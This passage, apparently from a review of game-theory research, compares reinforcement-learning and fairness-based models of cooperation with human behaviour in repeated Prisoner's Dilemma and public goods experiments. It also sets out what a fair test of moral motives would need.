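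The simulation had 1,000 players, each with three numbers, q, p and r, that could change over time. A player cooperated with probability q after defecting, and with probability px + r after cooperating, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated. Under several rules, players copied a neighbour's numbers, and most of these rules favoured neighbours who had earned more. Under another rule, players moved towards the best reply to what their neighbours had just done, and everyone ended up defecting. Neither this rule nor any of the copying rules matched the experiments.

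The rule that worked was reinforcement learning with an aspiration level, which is a payoff the player regards as satisfactory. Players become more likely to repeat an action that earned more than this level and less likely to repeat one that earned less. In the main simulations, the payoffs T, R, P and S were 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, the aspiration level was 0.5 and the learning rate was 0.1.

- If all the neighbours defect too, the player gets 0, which is 0.5 below the aspiration, and q rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.24.
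- If all the neighbours cooperate, the player gets 1.5, which is 1 above the aspiration, and q falls by 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 to 0.18.

Cooperation persists because players find mutual defection disappointing. The cooperation rate settled at around 30% on every network, and the three numbers settled near values that fit the experiments. The rule has no moral term. Players respond only to their own points, without looking at what others earned.

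This weakens the case for a norm, but the model assumes part of what it explains, because Cimini and Sánchez gave every player a moody rule at the start and learning only adjusted its parameters. The result also depends on the players' aspiration level. If players are dissatisfied even with mutual cooperation, they cooperate about half the time, and if they are content with mutual defection, cooperation can disappear. Cimini and Sánchez conclude that reinforcement learning is the only mechanism that works, but they mean the only one of those they tried, none of which included a moral motive. They could not check the model against individual participants because each person's data were too noisy.

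A model with a social motive can also fail on a pattern that selfish learning handles easily. Jung and Hoey (2017), in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated agents that try to act in keeping with shared feelings about social roles, such as how a friend or a scrooge treats people. They compared these agents with five known features of human play on networks:

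- The shape of the network makes little difference.
- Cooperation declines but does not vanish.
- Cooperators earn less than defectors.
- Most people are moody conditional cooperators.
- The rest range from people who always cooperate to people who always defect.

The agents reproduced four of the five, though they were moody in only a little over two-thirds of the set-ups. They did not reproduce the decline in cooperation that people showed with experience, and stayed much more cooperative than people did.

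### Predicting an experiment without its data

In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) set a harder test than checking for visual similarity. They tried to predict how much people would cooperate in a laboratory session without using any data on how those people played. Their data came from 17 papers and covered 161 sessions with 2,612 participants. In each session, people played a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with a new, randomly drawn partner.

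In their model, people learn only how to open a game. The probability of cooperating in the opening round is

1/(1 + e^−(α + βΔ + E)).

Δ measures how safe it is to cooperate. It is the probability of another round minus the threshold for cooperating with someone who is equally likely to play Grim or always defect. That threshold is 0.6 in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. E is the player's experience, which starts at 0. After each game, the model multiplies the player's points from that game by a learning rate λ, then adds the result to E if the player opened by cooperating or subtracts it if they opened by defecting. The model scales points so that mutual defection is worth 0 per round and mutual cooperation 1.

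After the opening, everyone cooperates with the same fixed probabilities, which are 99.5% after mutual cooperation, 35.5% after one player has defected, and 1.2% after mutual defection. The other estimates are α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182. The next table uses these estimates for a beginner in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game with a 0.8 probability of another round. The beginner has about a 50% chance of cooperating in the opening.

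| What happens in the first game | Points on the model's scale | Probability of opening the next game by cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate for five rounds | 5 | 71% |
| The player exploits the other once, then both defect | 2 | 41% |
| The other exploits the player once, then both defect | −0.5 | 47% |
| Both defect throughout | 0 | 50% |

The researchers estimated the model on some sessions and predicted average cooperation in the others. They then made the task harder by predicting sessions whose Δ lay outside the range used for estimation. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error.

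| Method | Other sessions | New range of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Regression on Δ | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 |
| Learning model | 11.7 | 13.3 |

The learning model has only six parameters and no moral term, since experience depends entirely on the player's own points. It predicts other sessions slightly more accurately than machine learning does, but the difference is not statistically significant. Its accuracy falls less than machine learning's when the games change. Allowing for two types of people with different parameters barely helped.

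Participants may still have had moral motives. One person may keep cooperating with a cooperator because defecting would feel wrong, and another because they fear retaliation. Both motives fit the 99.5%, which the model takes from the data and does not explain. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder did not try adding a moral term, but their results suggest that one would do little to improve predictions of averages in repeated games.

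The model is also a reason to be cautious about sorting people into moral types. Two players with the same learning rule can end up behaving differently, one cooperating and the other defecting, because they met different partners early on. Among simulated players with identical parameters, some consistently defect even in games that favour cooperation. A researcher who looked only at their later behaviour could easily mistake the effects of luck for a difference in values.

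### Cooperation that selfish learners do not reach

Ordinary Q-learners also respond to the rules of the game much as people do. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) found that their cooperation rates across many versions of the repeated game correlated with human rates at above 0.8. Even with a high correlation, one group could cooperate far more than the other, so their levels of cooperation need a separate comparison.

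*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of Q-learners trained on 12 versions of the game with people who had played the same versions, including 240 participants in new experiments. T, P and S were always 50, 25 and 12, while R and the probability of another round varied. The table shows how many percentage points more often people cooperated than Q-learners that remembered one round. In each cell, the first figure is for Q-learners that explored little and the second is for Q-learners that explored 50 times as much.

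| Probability of another round | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 8 | 21, 21 | 42, 45 |
| 0.75 | 19, 19 | 59, 60 | 37, 41 |
| 0.9 | 27, 36 | 41, 60 | 23, 7 |
| 0.95 | 19, 49 | 27, −2 | 28, −4 |

People cooperated at least a little in games where the algorithms almost never did. Kasberger and colleagues conclude that people cooperate more than the algorithms when cooperation is very risky or cannot be an equilibrium among selfish players. This gap is weak evidence of a moral motive. Only the top-left cell of the table has no cooperative equilibrium, and people cooperated about 8% of the time there. The rate in games of this kind was similar, at 10.5%, in the sessions that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder collected, and some of that cooperation must be error.

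The gap is largest in games where cooperation is a fairly safe equilibrium even for selfish players, so it reflects Q-learning more than morality. An algorithm that starts from nothing may fail to discover an arrangement that a selfish person could work out by thinking ahead. The size of the gap also depends on settings with no human counterpart. More exploration reversed the gap in two of the easiest games and widened it in several others.

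Similar averages can also come from different behaviour. People mostly used Tit for Tat and Grim. The algorithms almost never learned Grim, and often settled on Win-Stay Lose-Shift or a strange strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players using this last strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate exactly half the time.

### Fairness and the refusal to cooperate

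Stronger evidence against selfish learning comes from McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. They first model a learner that has a strategy for the repeated game and occasionally considers a slightly different one. A selfish learner switches if the new strategy would earn it more points. A learner using the alternative, which they call fairness-mediated team learning, usually accepts changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart.

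McAvoy and colleagues tested both rules in a game where cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of simulated pairs, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When a fair learner replaced one of them, most pairs cooperated. If both players are defecting, their payoffs are equal but low, so the fair learner starts cooperating some of the time to raise the total. Because its rule also favors equal payoffs, it does not cooperate unconditionally, and the selfish partner soon does better by cooperating as well.

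Learners need to aim for both a high total payoff and fairness. A learner that aimed only for a high total ended up cooperating with a defector, and one that aimed only for fairness settled on equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness worked about as badly as plain selfishness. In a population of selfish and fair learners, selfish learning wins if learners have fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies before they compare results, and fair learning takes over if they have more than about 60.

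These simulations show that selfish learning can be a poor way to earn points, but people might learn that way anyway. McAvoy and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing that their opponents were computer programs. One program was generous and another extortionate. Against either, a person earned the most by cooperating in every round. Doing so also made the payoffs equal against the generous program, but left the person as far behind as possible against the extortionate one.

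| Program | Cooperation in the first three rounds | Cooperation in the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | about 31% | 85.4% |
| Extortionate | about 31% | 33.3% |

Selfish learners should have learned to cooperate with both programs. Learners who care about fairness should cooperate less with the extortionate one, as the participants did. The study is unusually informative because the programs' strategies were fixed, so the researchers knew exactly which behavior earned the most. It also shows that a moral motive can make people less cooperative. Dislike of unequal outcomes could explain the difference between the programs, but a fixed bonus for cooperating, as in the double game, could not.

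The difference disappeared when people knew in advance that they were playing a computer. McAvoy and colleagues take this as support for fairness, since few people worry about being fair to a program. But a selfish person also has reason to treat the two cases differently, because refusing to cooperate could pressure an opponent who might be human into offering better terms, but it can't change how a fixed program plays. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against simple selfish learning than against selfish bargaining.

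### Reputation-seeking agents and human groups

The tests so far involve a choice between two actions. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, used Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river. They compared 120 people, playing in groups of five, with 120 neural-network agents. Each agent received its apples plus a reputation term,

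−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The formula resembles inequity aversion but compares contributions instead of payoffs. For each agent, α was between 2.4 and 3 and β between 0.16 and 0.2. An agent that cleaned 10 units less than average therefore lost 24 to 30 points, while one that cleaned 10 units more lost only about 2.

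Players were either anonymous or identifiable, with their own colours and a visible record of their recent cleaning. Both people and agents cleaned more and collected more apples when they were identifiable. Both also took turns cleaning the river rather than dividing it into territories. Groups that took turns more did better.

The first similarity is not very surprising, because the agents' extra motive depends on information about who has cleaned, which the researchers scrambled in the anonymous condition. Turn-taking is better evidence, because no part of the reward is for taking turns. But *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiment, offers an explanation that has little to do with reputation. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the others can see that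 the apples will soon run out, so the right moment to clean is easy to learn. Agents that move at random early in training would hardly ever stay within separate territories, so they have little chance to discover that solution.

Hughes and colleagues argue that agents with inequity aversion or similar motives would not cooperate less under anonymity, because those motives depend on how rewards are spread and not on who receives them. They infer this from how the models work and did not run those agents in the two conditions. They acknowledge that other mechanisms might fit the data, and that their agents know from the start that the group values cleaning.

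It's also unclear whether the human motive was moral. Players could give up 4 points to make another player lose 40, so an identifiable player who never cleaned risked being fined. A selfish person might clean to avoid fines or to keep others cleaning. By the end of the agents' training, the reputation term was tiny compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues think it worked mainly by steering agents towards cleaning while they were still learning, much as inequity aversion may have done in the earlier Cleanup experiments.

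### People who keep changing course

Most of these models give each player a fixed motive and let only behaviour change. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) question this assumption with data on 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. They write that differences in social preferences can explain what people contribute in the first round, but not how much they change afterwards. Earlier attempts to sort players into types left 16% to 32% of them unexplained, under labels such as "confused" or "others".

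They first clustered people by how their contributions changed over time. Their method treats two people as similar if their contributions follow the same pattern a few rounds apart, since one person's group may have stopped cooperating sooner than another's. For each cluster, they then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer two sets of rewards, one for a cooperative intention and one for a defecting intention, and estimated when people switched between the two intentions.

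The method recovered familiar types, such as people who always contribute and people who never do, but it also found that 21.4% of participants switched intentions often. A model with a fixed weight on guilt or universalising describes these people poorly unless their expectations about others vary just as widely. A switcher who defects will often return to cooperating, so a group that retaliates at once may lose cooperation it could have kept.

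The inferred "intention" means only that a person is acting as if contributing were rewarding. The reason could be moral, strategic or a misunderstanding. Economists have argued for decades about how much cooperation in these games comes from people who don't understand the payoffs, and Hausladen and colleagues regard the dispute as unresolved.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) includes the comparison missing from Realpe-Gómez and colleagues' study, using two agents trained in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One agent received only the reward for the task. The other received extra rewards for being predictable, for aligning with the other player's values and for taking account of who had the advantage. Only the agent with the extra rewards performed well and showed features of successful human coordination, such as behaving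 differently in the two roles. However, selfish players also gain from a shared convention in a coordination game, so the study can't show that people follow norms at their own expense.

### What a fair test needs

A moral model should be compared with a selfish model that has been fitted to the data just as thoroughly. Setting the moral weight to zero without refitting the other parameters is not enough, since the selfish version of Realpe-Gómez and colleagues' model matches average cooperation only after β is refitted. The selfish model should also be one that learns well. Fitting the data better than a Q-learner that has failed to find a profitable equilibrium proves little about morality, and Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model is a more demanding comparison.

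A learning model must also predict play in games it was not fitted to. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) tests this with 168,386 decisions from experiments with 30 different structures, which varied in their payoffs, their length and whether players sometimes made involuntary errors. It predicts play in each structure with a model fitted to the other 29. The model estimates the probability of cooperating from the rules of the game and, after the first round, from both players' last moves. Like most of the successful models here, it has no moral term, and it predicted individual actions better than a standard learning model.

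Nay and Vorobeychik also tested how well their model predicted individual actions, average cooperation and changes in cooperation over time. Testing individual actions is essential because the strange strategy in Kasberger and colleagues' experiment could match a human average of 50% while resembling no actual player. But overall accuracy can be misleading even for individual actions, since most play is repetitive and therefore easy to predict. Nay and Vorobeychik's model predicted 86% of actions correctly. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data, simply guessing that people cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after anything else would be right about 90% of the time after the opening round.

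The informative choices are the opening moves and those in rounds after one player has exploited the other, which make up only about a fifth of all rounds after the opening. To justify its extra parameters, a moral model should predict these choices better than a simpler model does. It should also predict whole sequences, including when a person will stop cooperating and whether they will start again. A model that is given the actual last move before each prediction can do well even if it cannot generate a realistic sequence on its own.

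Repeated play gives even selfish people a reason to cooperate. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which estimates altruism, envy and guilt from choices in repeated games, acknowledges this problem. Its participants could expect to meet the same person again, so their generosity was weaker evidence of altruism than giving in a one-shot game would be. Changing partners every round and hiding players' past moves removes most of this selfish motive while still giving people time to learn.

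One-shot games also allow sharper predictions. Suppose the second player in a 5, 3, 1, 0 game has seen the first cooperate, and the experimenter lowers S from 0 to −5. The second player still gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so a selfish one has no reason to change. But defecting now leaves the first player with −5 instead of 0, so the guilt weight needed to return cooperation falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the altruism weight falls from 2/3 to 1/4. If more people return cooperation after the change, that result is hard to explain with a model based only on a player's own points, even if the model predicts repeated games well.

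Random error also needs to be checked for, because it can look like a minority of moral players. Selfish players who choose with error in a one-shot game will cooperate less than half the time, but they may still cooperate often. If the gain from defecting is 1.3 points and the noise μ is 2, they cooperate 34% of the time. Multiplying all payoffs by ten would reduce this to below 1% if the noise stayed the same. It would not change the thresholds for altruism, guilt and universalising, which depend only on ratios of payoffs, but a fixed bonus for cooperating would lose most of its effect.

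Even in one-shot play, a decline in cooperation has two possible causes. People may be learning that defecting earns more, or they may still be willing to cooperate but be losing faith that others will. Asking participants in every round what they expect others to do would help to separate these explanations. So would moving experienced players into a group that they know has been cooperating. Players motivated by guilt should then cooperate again, while selfish players who have learned that defecting earns more should keep defecting.
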